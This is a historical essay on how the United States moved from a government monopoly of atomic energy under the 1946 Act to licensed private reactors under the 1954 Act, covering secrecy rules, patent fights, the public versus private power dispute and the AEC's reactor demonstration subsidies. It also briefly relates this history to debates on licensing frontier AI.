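# How the United States opened atomic energy to private industry, and what that suggests for licensing frontier AI

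## The government monopoly of 1946 and why it was opened

Between 1946 and 1954 atomic energy in the United States was a government monopoly. A federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and the factories that produced them, and it decided who could learn how the technology worked. Private companies took part mostly as its contractors. In August 1954 Congress passed a law that let private firms own reactors if they held a federal licence, and the American nuclear power industry grew from that law. No American utility had yet run a nuclear plant. Conventional fuels were plentiful, and the companies that wanted to enter the field would not pay the full cost of doing so, so the reasons for the change are not obvious.

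### How a reactor makes power, and what can go wrong

A nuclear power plant, like a coal-fired one, boils water and uses the steam to turn a turbine, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a nucleus of uranium 235 absorbs a neutron, it splits into lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. One pound of uranium 235 yields about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation.

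The uranium sits in the reactor as ceramic pellets inside long metal rods, and bundles of these rods make up the core. Fission releases neutrons that move too fast to cause further fissions efficiently, so most reactors have a moderator, a substance such as water or graphite that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators push them into the core to stop the reaction and draw them out to start it. A coolant carries the heat away. In a light-water reactor, the type that came to dominate US nuclear power, ordinary water is both moderator and coolant.

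Most uranium is uranium 238, which does not split readily but can absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium 239. Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so a reactor running on natural or lightly enriched uranium makes potential bomb material while it makes heat. This fact did much to shape the law. A fast breeder reactor, which has no moderator, uses the same process and is designed to make more fissionable material than it consumes.

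The danger comes from the fragments of the split atoms, which engineers call fission products. Many are highly radioactive, and they account for most of the radioactivity in used fuel. In normal operation they stay inside the fuel rods, but they keep giving off heat as they decay, and control rods cannot stop that. If a reactor loses its coolant, this heat can melt the fuel even after the chain reaction has ended. If the vessel and the building around it also fail, fission products escape into the air and water. Designers had to plan to contain them during accidents as well as in normal operation.

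### What the state kept for itself

President Harry Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The fight over the bill was mainly about whether soldiers or civilians would run the new agency. A War Department draft implied military control, and atomic scientists protested. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then produced the version that put civilians in charge, with a military committee alongside them. State ownership itself was much less controversial. Mazuzan and Walker remark that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed it after careers spent opposing big government. The Manhattan Project, which built the wartime bomb, had been a government enterprise from the start, and with the Cold War beginning, few people in Washington wanted to relax government control.

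The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the AEC judged capable of releasing substantial energy in a chain reaction. A private researcher who lawfully made some would be compensated and might be allowed to keep possession of it, but could not own it. The AEC would also own all production plants, except research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Miners could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

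In principle, the Act allowed civilian use of atomic energy. The AEC could license equipment that ran on it, after first sending the President a report on the equipment's practical value and its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President would pass the report to Congress, and the AEC then had to wait ninety days of session before issuing a licence. But Congress also barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material in the process, with exceptions for research and for the AEC's own plants. Since a uranium-fuelled reactor inevitably produces plutonium, a utility had little chance of qualifying. Congress also abolished private patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material.

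The controls on information were more unusual. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. This data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the AEC decided that publication would do no harm, whereas ordinary military information became secret only when an official decided that it needed protection. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but the drafters found it hard to draw a line between the two, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system. News of Soviet atomic spying, which broke in early 1946, pushed Congress further towards control. Nobody could see Restricted Data without an investigation by the Federal Bureau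 of Investigation, and passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. As a result, a power company's engineers could not find out enough about reactors to judge whether one would be profitable.

Five commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, ran the AEC, and a general manager under them handled daily business. The first chairman, David Lilienthal, came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer. The commissioners kept the Manhattan Project's practice of hiring outside organizations to operate government-owned facilities. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. This arrangement gave a few companies knowledge of atomic technology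 that their competitors could not legally acquire.

To oversee the AEC, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic legislation went through it. It was the only joint committee that could receive bills and recommend them to both houses, which made it unusually powerful when it later considered private reactors.

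### How industry got a foot in the door

The 1946 Act listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, and leading AEC officials thought industry would develop power reactors best. But they were in no hurry, because uranium was scarce and weapons came first. In October 1947 Lilienthal told an audience in Detroit that atomic power was far off, but he also announced an advisory group of industrialists who could look through secret AEC work for commercial possibilities. After a year the group asked for more declassification and more contact with AEC staff. Philip Sporn, the head of a New York power company, kept asking Lilienthal for reactor data until the AEC let a second private committee see some in August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that same month, and military work displaced other work.

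Lilienthal resigned in February 1950 and then spoke publicly about what had frustrated him in office. That June he wrote in the popular magazine *Collier's* that no Soviet industry was "more completely owned by the state" than the industrial atom in America. He blamed the 1946 Act and wanted it repealed. The comparison was harsh during the Cold War, and Mazuzan and Walker treat the article as the start of the campaign to change the law.

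Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company had meanwhile proposed to the AEC that Monsanto design, build and run atomic plants at its own expense, producing both electricity and plutonium. Thomas knew that electricity from a reactor would cost too much to compete, but that the AEC needed plutonium for its expanding arsenal, and sales to the government would cover the difference. Dow Chemical and the utility Detroit Edison made a similar proposal that autumn. So the earliest offers of private money depended on a guaranteed military customer.

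The AEC turned these approaches into the Industrial Participation Program, which it announced in January 1951. Each group of companies got security clearances for some of its technical staff, studied the AEC's existing reactor data and wrote a report on whether its favoured design was feasible. If a design looked promising, the AEC would consider paying for development. Two more groups joined at once, Commonwealth Edison of Chicago and a partnership of the builder Bechtel with Pacific Gas and Electric, and a second round followed in 1952. Most of the groups planned to make plutonium as well as power, but they favoured different reactors. The first four studied breeders, as well as reactors that used graphite or heavy water as moderator and sodium, helium or water as coolant. None of the designs that Mazuzan and Walker list for them used ordinary water as both moderator and coolant, the arrangement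 that later dominated the market.

The Joint Committee paid little attention to civilian power until the summer of 1952. That autumn its staff finished a 400-page compendium, *Atomic Power and Private Enterprise*, which combined papers on law, secrecy and technology with an informal poll of executives, officials, scientists and lawyers. The poll showed strong interest in nuclear power. The study also showed that the 1946 Act could not accommodate the financial and administrative arrangements a commercial industry would need.

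Public hearings followed in June 1953 and lasted a month. More than fifty people spoke for forty-six companies, organisations and agencies. Nearly everyone agreed that atomic power mattered for the future economy, and most said it would not come without government help, especially in research and investment. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the AEC, gave the committee a statement that obscured a disagreement. His staff had wanted the government to develop atomic power with private assistance, while advisers to the new President, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted private companies to develop it with government assistance. Dean proposed that government and industry both take part and left open how much each would pay.

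### Shippingport

The first large civilian project shows who bore the costs in practice. In 1953 the administration decided that a reactor Westinghouse had begun designing for an aircraft carrier was too expensive, and cancelled it. The AEC proposed to remove the naval features from the design and use the rest for a power station. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of submarine reactors, took on the project, and the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh offered a site it owned at Shippingport, on the Ohio River.

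Under the agreement, the AEC owned the reactor and paid for most of it, and Westinghouse designed it. Duquesne supplied the land, turbine and generator at its own expense, contributed to the cost of the reactor, and ran the whole plant. It bought the reactor's steam from the AEC and sold up to sixty megawatts of electricity to its customers. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a Department of Energy history, records that the AEC thought Duquesne's offer almost too good to believe. Even so, the government took on the risky part, the reactor, both because the 1946 Act required it to own the reactor and because the cost was more than private industry was prepared to commit.

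Shippingport used a pressurized-water reactor because it was the only design ready to build at full scale. The prospect of cheap electricity had little to do with the choice. In this kind of light-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core without boiling and passes it to a second circuit, where steam forms. Rickover's team had already made the design work in a land-based submarine prototype, which produced power in May 1953. *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2014) recounts that when the AEC picked five designs for a five-year development plan, it ranked this one last for long-term economic promise. A reactor with its fuel dissolved in liquid ranked first. Shippingport nevertheless gave the pressurized-water design a lead over its rivals.

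### Why the government let go

Supporters of opening the field often cited future energy needs. In 1952 a presidential commission led by CBS chairman William Paley had warned that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975. This was a reason to do research but little reason to rush, since by Mazuzan and Walker's reckoning the country's own need for nuclear electricity looked at least a generation away.

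Fear of being overtaken made the matter urgent. Britain was making quick progress, but American officials were much more alarmed that the Soviet Union might be first with civilian atomic power. Other countries needed new sources of energy sooner than the United States did, and Thomas Murray, one of the AEC commissioners, warned in October 1953 that those short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won what he called the "nuclear power race". Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the 1954 law owed something to long-range energy forecasts but most to the wish to keep American leadership and prestige. Their opening chapter is drawn from *Controlling the Atom*, so the two books are not independent sources on this point. The Department of Energy historians offer some separate support, writing that Eisenhower expected other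 nations to acquire nuclear knowledge by their own efforts before long and wanted to use the American lead while it lasted.

Rivalry was one motive for Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, known as Atoms for Peace, but not the only one. The Soviet Union had set off a thermonuclear device in August, and he had spent months looking for a way to speak frankly about nuclear war without only frightening people. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He admitted in private that the plan would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda and also sincere, which seems fair. The speech committed him to changing US law, because the 1946 Act severely restricted atomic cooperation with other countries.

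A government in a race for prestige can build and own the reactors itself, and in 1954 Democrats in Congress argued that only a strong federal programme would keep the country ahead. Eisenhower wanted private companies to own them because he believed in business. He told Congress in February 1954 that companies would develop the technology faster and more efficiently than the government could, and at the lowest cost to taxpayers and customers. Private ownership also suited his budget, since the administration wanted nuclear power but did not intend to spend heavily on it.

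Industry did not want to spend heavily either. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that companies were ready to use their own funds, but Alfred Iddles of Babcock and Wilcox, a large equipment maker, said that private capital would come only if the terms were attractive enough. The hearings of 1953 had already shown that industry as a whole would not bear the full cost of development, and Eisenhower himself doubted that companies would take part without large subsidies. In March 1953 his National Security Council had accepted that the government would have to keep paying for long-term research even after the law changed, but it expected owners to carry the financial risks of their plants, as in any other business. When Eisenhower signed the new Act on 30 August 1954, it was still unclear who would pay for the first private reactors.

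People now bring up this history in arguments about artificial intelligence. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons with nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric and policy debate on AI, and thinks they are misdirecting policy. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) wants a Joint Committee on AI like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the 1940s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, as one possible model for a new agency. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it publicly owned, while the free-market R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes even a partial government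 stake. In 1954 the government owned the technology and had to work out what private firms would need before they entered the industry, and what it should keep under its own control. Anyone who wants licensing or public control of AI has to settle much the same questions of money, liability and safety, but with firms that already own the technology.

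## What the 1954 Act changed, and the fight over who would build reactors

The 1954 Act let private companies own reactors, but the government still owned the uranium inside them. Congress also eased the rules on secrecy and patents, and it kept the AEC out of the business of selling electricity. The most bitter arguments that summer were about whether public bodies or investor-owned utilities should supply the country's electricity, and they continued for years after the law passed.

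### How the bill took shape

In February 1954 the AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills, one on private participation and one on secrecy and foreign cooperation. The committee's chairman, Republican congressman Sterling Cole, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President almost unlimited authority. He wrote a single new bill with Senator Bourke Hickenlooper and two committee staff members. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the committee's counsel, George Norris, Jr., took the provisions for licensing reactor owners almost word for word from the rules for broadcasters in the Federal Communications Act of 1934.

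The committee also had to settle a dispute within the AEC over the chairman's power. The committee's draft called the chairman the agency's "principal officer", and Commissioner Thomas Murray objected that the phrase would let one man run the agency. The chairman at the time was Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker who also served as Eisenhower's special adviser on atomic energy. Congress made the chairman the "official spokesman" instead and gave all five commissioners equal authority.

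### What companies gained

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the AEC as the sole owner of plants that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, except those with an AEC licence. So a reactor that made plutonium as a by-product no longer had to belong to the government, but its owner needed one approval to build it and another to run it.

This was a weaker kind of ownership than a utility had over a coal plant. A commercial licence could last at most forty years before renewal, and the owner could not transfer it without the AEC's written consent. Foreign-controlled companies could not hold a licence. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate, though it had to pay compensation for any damage. Congress also worried about monopoly, so before issuing a commercial licence the AEC generally had to ask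 the Attorney General, who had up to ninety days to answer, whether it would conflict with the antitrust laws.

The Act hardly changed the definition of Restricted Data, which still covered power reactors, but it told the AEC to review this information continuously and release whatever it could without "undue risk" to national security. It also gave companies easier access to what remained secret. A licence holder had to agree in writing to keep Restricted Data from employees until the government had investigated and approved them. The Civil Service Commission, the government's personnel agency, took over most of these investigations from the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which still investigated people in the most sensitive posts and any case that raised doubts about loyalty. The AEC could also match the depth of an investigation to the importance of the data, so it could vet a reactor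 engineer less thoroughly than a weapons designer.

The Act also let the President authorise the AEC to share reactor data with other countries under formal agreements, as Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal required. Each agreement had to spend thirty days before the Joint Committee while Congress was in session. This peaceful cooperation could not include data on the design or manufacture of weapons.

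Patents caused more trouble, because the Joint Committee's draft would have dropped the special patent rules of 1946 without any transition. Strauss and Eisenhower objected that a few companies had spent years learning the technology as AEC contractors, and with ordinary patent rights they might be able to shut out everyone else. They asked for a period of compulsory licensing, in which the owner of an important patent would have to let competitors use it for a fee.

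Congress agreed to five years of compulsory patent licensing, covering patents filed for before 1 September 1959. A company that held or wanted an atomic licence could ask the AEC for the right to use someone else's invention, and the AEC had to hold a hearing within sixty days. To grant the request, it had to find that the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy, that the applicant's work depended on it and served the purposes of the Act, and that the owner would not license it on reasonable terms. The owner then received a royalty. If the two sides could not agree on the amount, the AEC set it, and had to consider how far federally financed research had contributed to the patent. No court could stop the new user from using the invention in the meantime.

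Under the Act, this rule could apply to any important patent in the field, including one that a company had developed with its own money. Mazuzan and Walker describe it more narrowly, as a rule for patents developed under government contracts. A stricter rule covered inventions made under an AEC contract, which belonged to the government unless the AEC gave up its claim.

### What the government kept

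The AEC told Congress that it would be impractical to let companies own reactors while the government owned the fuel, and most of the industry agreed. Alfred Iddles of Babcock and Wilcox named federal fuel ownership, along with the licensing rules, as a reason investors might stay away. The Joint Committee still refused to allow private ownership of the fuel, because it judged that Congress would never let private parties own enough fissionable material to make a bomb.

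Congress therefore declared that the federal government owned all "special nuclear material" in the country, including any plutonium that formed in a private company's reactor. The 1946 Act had called this material "fissionable material". A company could possess it under licence and pay to use it, and the government would pay a fair price for the plutonium the company produced. Congress formally found that federal ownership was essential to national defence, but repealed that finding in August 1964, according to the text of the Act as amended to 2024.

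Supporters of private power also wanted to be sure that the AEC would not compete with it. Congress barred the AEC from selling electricity commercially, except for power that its own research or production plants generated in the course of their work. The AEC could still build experimental reactors of any size and sell their power, so the Act ruled out a federal nuclear utility but did not settle how many reactors the government would build for research. Another section, headed "No Subsidy", barred the AEC from spending money to build or operate licensed plants, except under research arrangements, which could include demonstrations of commercial value. The AEC soon used these arrangements to help utilities.

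Congress also required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, as far as national security and public health and safety allowed. The five commissioners now had to both bring companies into the field and regulate them.

### How little Congress said about safety

The phrase "health and safety of the public" recurs throughout the Act, but Congress did not define how safe a reactor had to be. An applicant had to supply enough information for the AEC to find that the plant would give the public "adequate protection". Congress left the AEC to decide what standards to set for a reactor's design, location and operation. For reactors licensed as research and development projects, Congress told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with its duties.

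Legislators had reason to leave the law vague. Nobody knew which kinds of reactor would succeed, and they did not want to write rigid rules for a technology that engineers were still working out. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, expected his industry to become one of the most heavily regulated in America. He did not object to that, but mainly wanted the rules to be clear.

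But Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the dangers in the legislative record. The House and Senate reports on the bill noted that people had little experience of the health hazards of atomic plants in 1946, but said that by 1954 it was "evident" that wider participation need not endanger the public. The experience gained in between came from government plants, and the Manhattan Project had put its big plutonium reactors at Hanford partly because the area was isolated. Power companies would want to build much closer to their customers. The reports were a poor basis for confidence that this would be safe, yet neither the administration nor the Joint Committee nor the AEC seems to have worried much about whether the agency could protect the public.

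### Public power, private power and a coal plant

Americans had been arguing about who should supply electricity since long before nuclear power existed. Most customers bought it from investor-owned utilities, while others bought public power, supplied by federal, municipal or cooperative bodies. Most Democrats considered the largest federal supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a success, but the private companies and their Republican allies saw it as a threat.

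Democrats who favoured public power saw the atomic energy bill as a giveaway. Taxpayers had paid for the Manhattan Project and for almost all atomic development since. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, puts the cost of one three-year expansion of the AEC's weapons-material plants, begun in 1950, at three billion dollars. The bill would let the few large companies that had worked as contractors profit from what they had learned, and the Democrats feared that these companies would form a monopoly and leave public power with no part in atomic energy. They also doubted that private investors would move quickly enough to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union.

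Republicans and industry replied that the government could protect the public through licences without owning the plants. They argued that private companies would look for the cheapest way to make electricity and would risk their own money doing it. When he signed the Act, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President* (1954) that its provisions were "designed eventually to relieve the taxpayer" of the enormous cost of commercial development, and he predicted that the law would advance both public and private atomic power.

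Both sides' arguments had weaknesses. "Giveaway" overstated what Congress was doing, because the government was keeping its factories and fuel, and towns and cooperatives could apply for reactor licences on the same terms as private utilities. But companies did receive knowledge, which the large contractors were much better placed to use than a small town was. The Republicans' argument about saving taxpayers money had a bigger problem, because industry would not pay the full cost of development and any relief was a long way off.

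The argument became much angrier when news broke during the hearings of a proposed contract for a coal-fired power station. The AEC needed huge amounts of electricity for its uranium enrichment plants and bought much of it from the TVA. Under the Dixon-Yates contract, named after the heads of two private utility groups, the AEC would instead pay for power from a plant that the groups planned to build on the Mississippi River. That power could go into the TVA's system, rather than to the AEC, to replace what the TVA was sending to the enrichment plants. Holl and colleagues write that Democrats suspected the administration of using the AEC to undermine the TVA. Democrats now had a reason to distrust the agency that would decide who could build reactors.

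The administration wanted the new atomic law to authorise such deals. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat on the Joint Committee, proposed to allow power contracts only with companies that supplied the AEC's plants directly, which would have ruled out Dixon-Yates. The Senate rejected his amendment on 21 July by 55 votes to 36, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*, 1954). The final Act let the AEC buy replacement power for the TVA under contracts of up to twenty-five years. But, as Anderson had asked, new contracts had to go to the Joint Committee and could not take effect for thirty days unless the committee waived the wait.

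Opponents of the bill held up the Senate with one of the longest filibusters in its history, in which senators kept talking to prevent a vote. The filibuster failed to stop the bill, but opponents later defeated a compromise that negotiators had reached between the House and Senate versions. The Senate rejected it on 13 August by 48 to 41, according to Voteview's record of Senate vote 242 (1954). After more argument over patents, the final law kept the five years of compulsory licensing. Eisenhower cancelled the Dixon-Yates contract in 1955, but Democrats were still campaigning on it a year later.

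### The Gore-Holifield bill

Democrats won control of Congress in November 1954, and Anderson became chairman of the Joint Committee. The AEC planned to persuade private companies to finance, build and run a plant of each promising design, with limited government help. By 1956 the committee's Democrats thought this was too slow. Few companies had come forward, and the Democrats doubted both the AEC's enthusiasm for nuclear power and the willingness of private business to build an industry.

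In the spring of 1956 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California introduced a bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six large nuclear power plants in different parts of the country. Companies could still have built and owned reactors, but the government would no longer have had to wait for them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) sent the bill to Congress on 29 June with a report entitled *Civilian atomic power acceleration program*.

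Gore defended the plan mainly on Cold War grounds. He argued that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic", and that the United States had a moral duty to develop this new source of energy and disprove Soviet claims that Americans were warmongers. Eisenhower had made a similar argument to the United Nations in 1953. Strauss suspected that the Democrats really wanted an "atomic TVA", and he fought the bill throughout. His suspicion was reasonable, since six government plants across the country could have become the start of a federal power system. But the Democrats also had good reason to complain about the slow pace, because no private company had yet completed a full-scale nuclear power plant.

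According to Holl and colleagues, the bill passed the Senate easily after bitter debate and many amendments, but lost in the House by twelve votes. Democrats had a majority in the House, so the bill could have passed if all of them had turned up and voted for it. Strauss was jubilant and felt the result vindicated the administration. Anderson came away convinced that Strauss opposed nuclear power itself.

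Atomic power was also an issue in that year's presidential campaign. Senator Estes Kefauver, seeking the Democratic nomination, complained in May that the country had "fallen woefully behind" the Soviet Union, Britain and France because Eisenhower insisted on leaving commercial development to private industry. A month later he blamed "Republican Freebooters". At their convention in August, Democrats accused the AEC of being too slow, too secretive and too cautious. They did not attack the nuclear programme as reckless or dangerous to the environment. Republicans also wanted more reactors, and disagreed with Democrats mainly about who should pay for and own them. Neither major party argued for building more slowly until the country understood the risks.

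### What public power kept

The defeat of the Gore-Holifield bill left private companies in the leading role Eisenhower had wanted. They could own reactors and hold patents, and they did not have to compete with a government fleet. But the 1954 Act also gave public power several protections. When the AEC sold electricity from its own plants, it had to favour public bodies and cooperatives, or private utilities serving areas with expensive electricity and no public supplier. Before licensing a commercial nuclear power plant, the AEC had to notify nearby towns, cooperatives and utilities. If there were more applicants than opportunities, it had to give preference to plants in areas with expensive electricity and to public or cooperative applicants.

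These licensing preferences were weaker than they sounded, because they applied only to full commercial licences, and the AEC could not issue one until it had found in writing that the type of reactor was of practical value. Until then, a public body had no special claim on a licence. Public power groups got more help at first from the AEC's decision in September 1955 to invite them to propose small reactors. The AEC kept ownership of the parts of these plants that it had paid for, much as it had at Shippingport.

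Anderson also gained influence over the reactor programme without new government plants. Reactor manufacturers badly wanted a law to protect them from the cost of accidents, and in March 1957 he warned Strauss that it would make no progress until the administration cooperated with the Joint Committee. Then Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, charged that the AEC's programme of aid to private reactors was illegal because Congress had not approved each project. Holl and colleagues think Cannon was technically wrong because the money came from the AEC's operating budget. Anderson nevertheless used the charge to propose that the Joint Committee authorise future projects. The AEC reluctantly accepted, so the Democrats who had failed to make the government build reactors could now decide which private ones it would help.

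The old dispute returned in 1961, over a government reactor at Hanford. The AEC could legally sell electricity from its plutonium plants, and President John F. Kennedy wanted $95 million for equipment to generate it. Hickenlooper tried to remove the money, but in July the Senate voted 54 to 36 to keep it, according to Voteview's record of Senate vote 97 (1961). Three weeks later, the House voted 235 to 164 to tell its negotiators to reject the generators, according to Voteview's record of House vote 70 (1961).

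## Subsidies to bring reluctant utilities into nuclear power

The 1954 Act let utilities own reactors, but most preferred to wait and see. A nuclear plant would cost much more to build and run than a coal plant, at least at first, and nobody knew how well it would work or how much damage an accident might do. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said in 1954 that nuclear power could provide electricity "too cheap to meter". Mazuzan and Walker read this as a long-range hope and think Strauss knew that the heavy investment would put companies off. In 1957 an American Management Association symposium concluded that the nuclear industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for another decade.

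On 10 January 1955 the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, its plan for getting companies to build a plant of each promising design with limited federal help.

### The first round

In the first round, the AEC offered companies a seven-year waiver of the charges for using government-owned fuel. They would still pay for the fuel they consumed and for services such as recovering material from used fuel, according to a history of these projects in the Electric Power Research Institute's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2016). The AEC would also do agreed research free in its own laboratories and pay a fixed sum towards research done elsewhere.

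The AEC fixed the sum in advance, so the owner bore the risk of delays and overruns. Davis (2014), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III*, quotes the AEC's policy that any overruns "must be borne by the industrial organization". The AEC could also share the results of the research it paid for, so that nobody could accuse it of favouring one firm.

A board of five AEC reactor officials judged the proposals by five criteria:

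- the project's probable contribution to competitive nuclear power
- its cost to the AEC
- the financial risk that the proposer would take
- the proposer's competence and responsibility
- the proposer's assurances that it would not abandon the project

Four proposals arrived by the April deadline: a pressurized-water reactor from a group of New England utilities, a sodium-cooled reactor from a Nebraska public power district, a fast breeder from a consortium led by Detroit Edison, and a boiling-water reactor from a group led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago. Holl and colleagues think the criteria were too broad to guide applicants. No proposal strictly followed them, and two applicants in effect asked for government projects with some industrial participation.

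### Why the AEC went back to owning reactors

Small utilities complained that they could not afford to take part in the first round and had no use for such large plants. The National Security Council also wanted small reactors, which might sell better abroad. In September 1955 the AEC therefore invited proposals for plants of 5 to 40 megawatts. It offered to pay for and own the reactor while the utility supplied the rest of the plant, as at Shippingport. Federal ownership also avoided the 1954 Act's ban on subsidising the construction of licensed plants.

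Six municipal or cooperative utilities and the University of Florida applied. The AEC chose four proposals for negotiation, but more than a year later it had no agreements, because the utilities still did not want the financial risk. It then changed the rules so that it could hire the reactor manufacturer directly. Only two of the original proposals led to plants, at Elk River in Minnesota and Piqua in Ohio.

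Neither the local power cooperative nor the first manufacturer was willing to accept the risk of the 22-megawatt Elk River plant. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Review of Proposals Under Power Demonstration Program* (1957), the record of a hearing that September, the AEC promised the cooperative an arrangement with "no loss" and no profit. If running its system cost the cooperative more with the reactor than with an ordinary boiler, the AEC would pay the difference, and if it cost less, the cooperative would pay the AEC. The manufacturer, American Machine & Foundry, was to pay any construction costs above an agreed ceiling, but the night before the hearing it told the AEC that it would not go ahead at that price. The AEC withdrew the project from the committee's consideration, and another manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, eventually supplied the reactor.

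### Back to private ownership

The AEC opened a third round in January 1957, under pressure from the Joint Committee to build more reactors. The round returned to roughly the first-round terms, with private utilities owning the plants, and encouraged advanced designs. It also offered five years' free use of heavy water for reactors that ran on natural uranium.

In the cost estimates it gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1957, the AEC expected to pay about a quarter of the cost when a utility owned the reactor and about three quarters when the government owned it. At Pathfinder, a third-round plant in South Dakota, the AEC would contribute at most $7 million, and the utility and its partners about $22.8 million. At Hallam, in Nebraska, the AEC would own the reactor and expected to contribute $51.5 million, against $16.6 million from the power district. At Elk River, the AEC would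 contribute $10 million, and the cooperative and the manufacturer $2.75 million, though the manufacturer later asked for more.

By August 1962 the AEC thought industry could pay a larger share. In a modified third round it asked for plants of at least 400 megawatts and accepted only proven designs. The federal government would contribute up to 10 per cent of a plant's cost, in the form of research before construction, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the Department of Energy. The AEC could also waive fuel charges, and the owners had to pay for everything else.

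The table follows Holl and colleagues' list of projects, which ends in 1984. "First-round terms" means research aid and help with fuel charges.

| Plant | Type and size in megawatts | Reactor owner | Federal contribution | First chain reaction | Fate by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | | | |
| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Pressurized water, 175 | Yankee Atomic Electric | $5 million for research; fuel charges waived | 1960 | Running |
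| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated, 75 | AEC | $51.5 million (1957 estimate) | 1962 | Closed 1964 |
| Fermi, Michigan | Fast breeder, 61 | Power Reactor Development Company | First-round terms | 1963 | Partial meltdown 1966; decommissioned 1972 |
| **Second round** | | | | | |
| Elk River, Minnesota | Boiling water, 22 | AEC | $10 million (1957 estimate) | 1962 | Closed 1968 |
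| Piqua, Ohio | Organic-cooled, 11.4 | AEC | Reactor, research and first fuel load | 1963 | Closed 1966 |
| BONUS, Puerto Rico | Boiling water with superheat, 16.5 | AEC | Reactor, research and first fuel load | 1964 | Closed 1968 |
| La Crosse, Wisconsin | Boiling water, 50 | AEC | Reactor, research and first fuel load | 1967 | Running |
| **Third round** | | | | | |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | Boiling water, 72 | Consumers Power | First-round terms | 1962 | Running |
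| Carolinas-Virginia, South Carolina | Heavy water, 17 | Utility group | First-round terms | 1963 | Closed 1967 |
| Pathfinder, South Dakota | Boiling water with superheat, 58.5 | Northern States Power | $7 million at most | 1964 | Closed 1967 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Gas-cooled, 40 | Philadelphia Electric | First-round terms | 1966 | Closed 1974 |
| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Gas-cooled, 330 | Public Service Company of Colorado | First-round terms | 1974 | Running |
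| **Modified third round** | | | | | |
| San Onofre, California | Pressurized water, 450 | Two California utilities | Limited research and design aid | 1967 | Running |
| Connecticut Yankee, Connecticut | Pressurized water, 575 | Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power | Limited research and design aid | 1967 | Running |
| Malibu, California | Pressurized water | City of Los Angeles | Limited research and design aid | Never built | Cancelled 1972 |

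### Yankee Rowe, Hallam and Piqua

Ten New England utilities formed the Yankee Atomic Electric Company to build the Yankee Rowe plant. To move quickly, they chose the pressurized-water reactor the Navy already used in submarines. They also hired Westinghouse and Stone & Webster, the firms building the Shippingport plant. The utilities provided 35 per cent of the capital by buying shares, insurance companies lent another 35 per cent, and 28 banks lent the rest. The nuclear engineer Touran (2024) writes in *The Yankee Rowe Story* that the plant came in 23 per cent under budget and helped persuade other utilities to order light-water reactors.

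In 1955 the AEC's selection board rated Hallam's design about as technically feasible as the pressurized-water reactor, although engineers had little experience of running a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A small sodium-cooled experiment in California first produced power in July 1957. Two months later the AEC settled the contract for the Hallam reactor, which would be more than eleven times as large.

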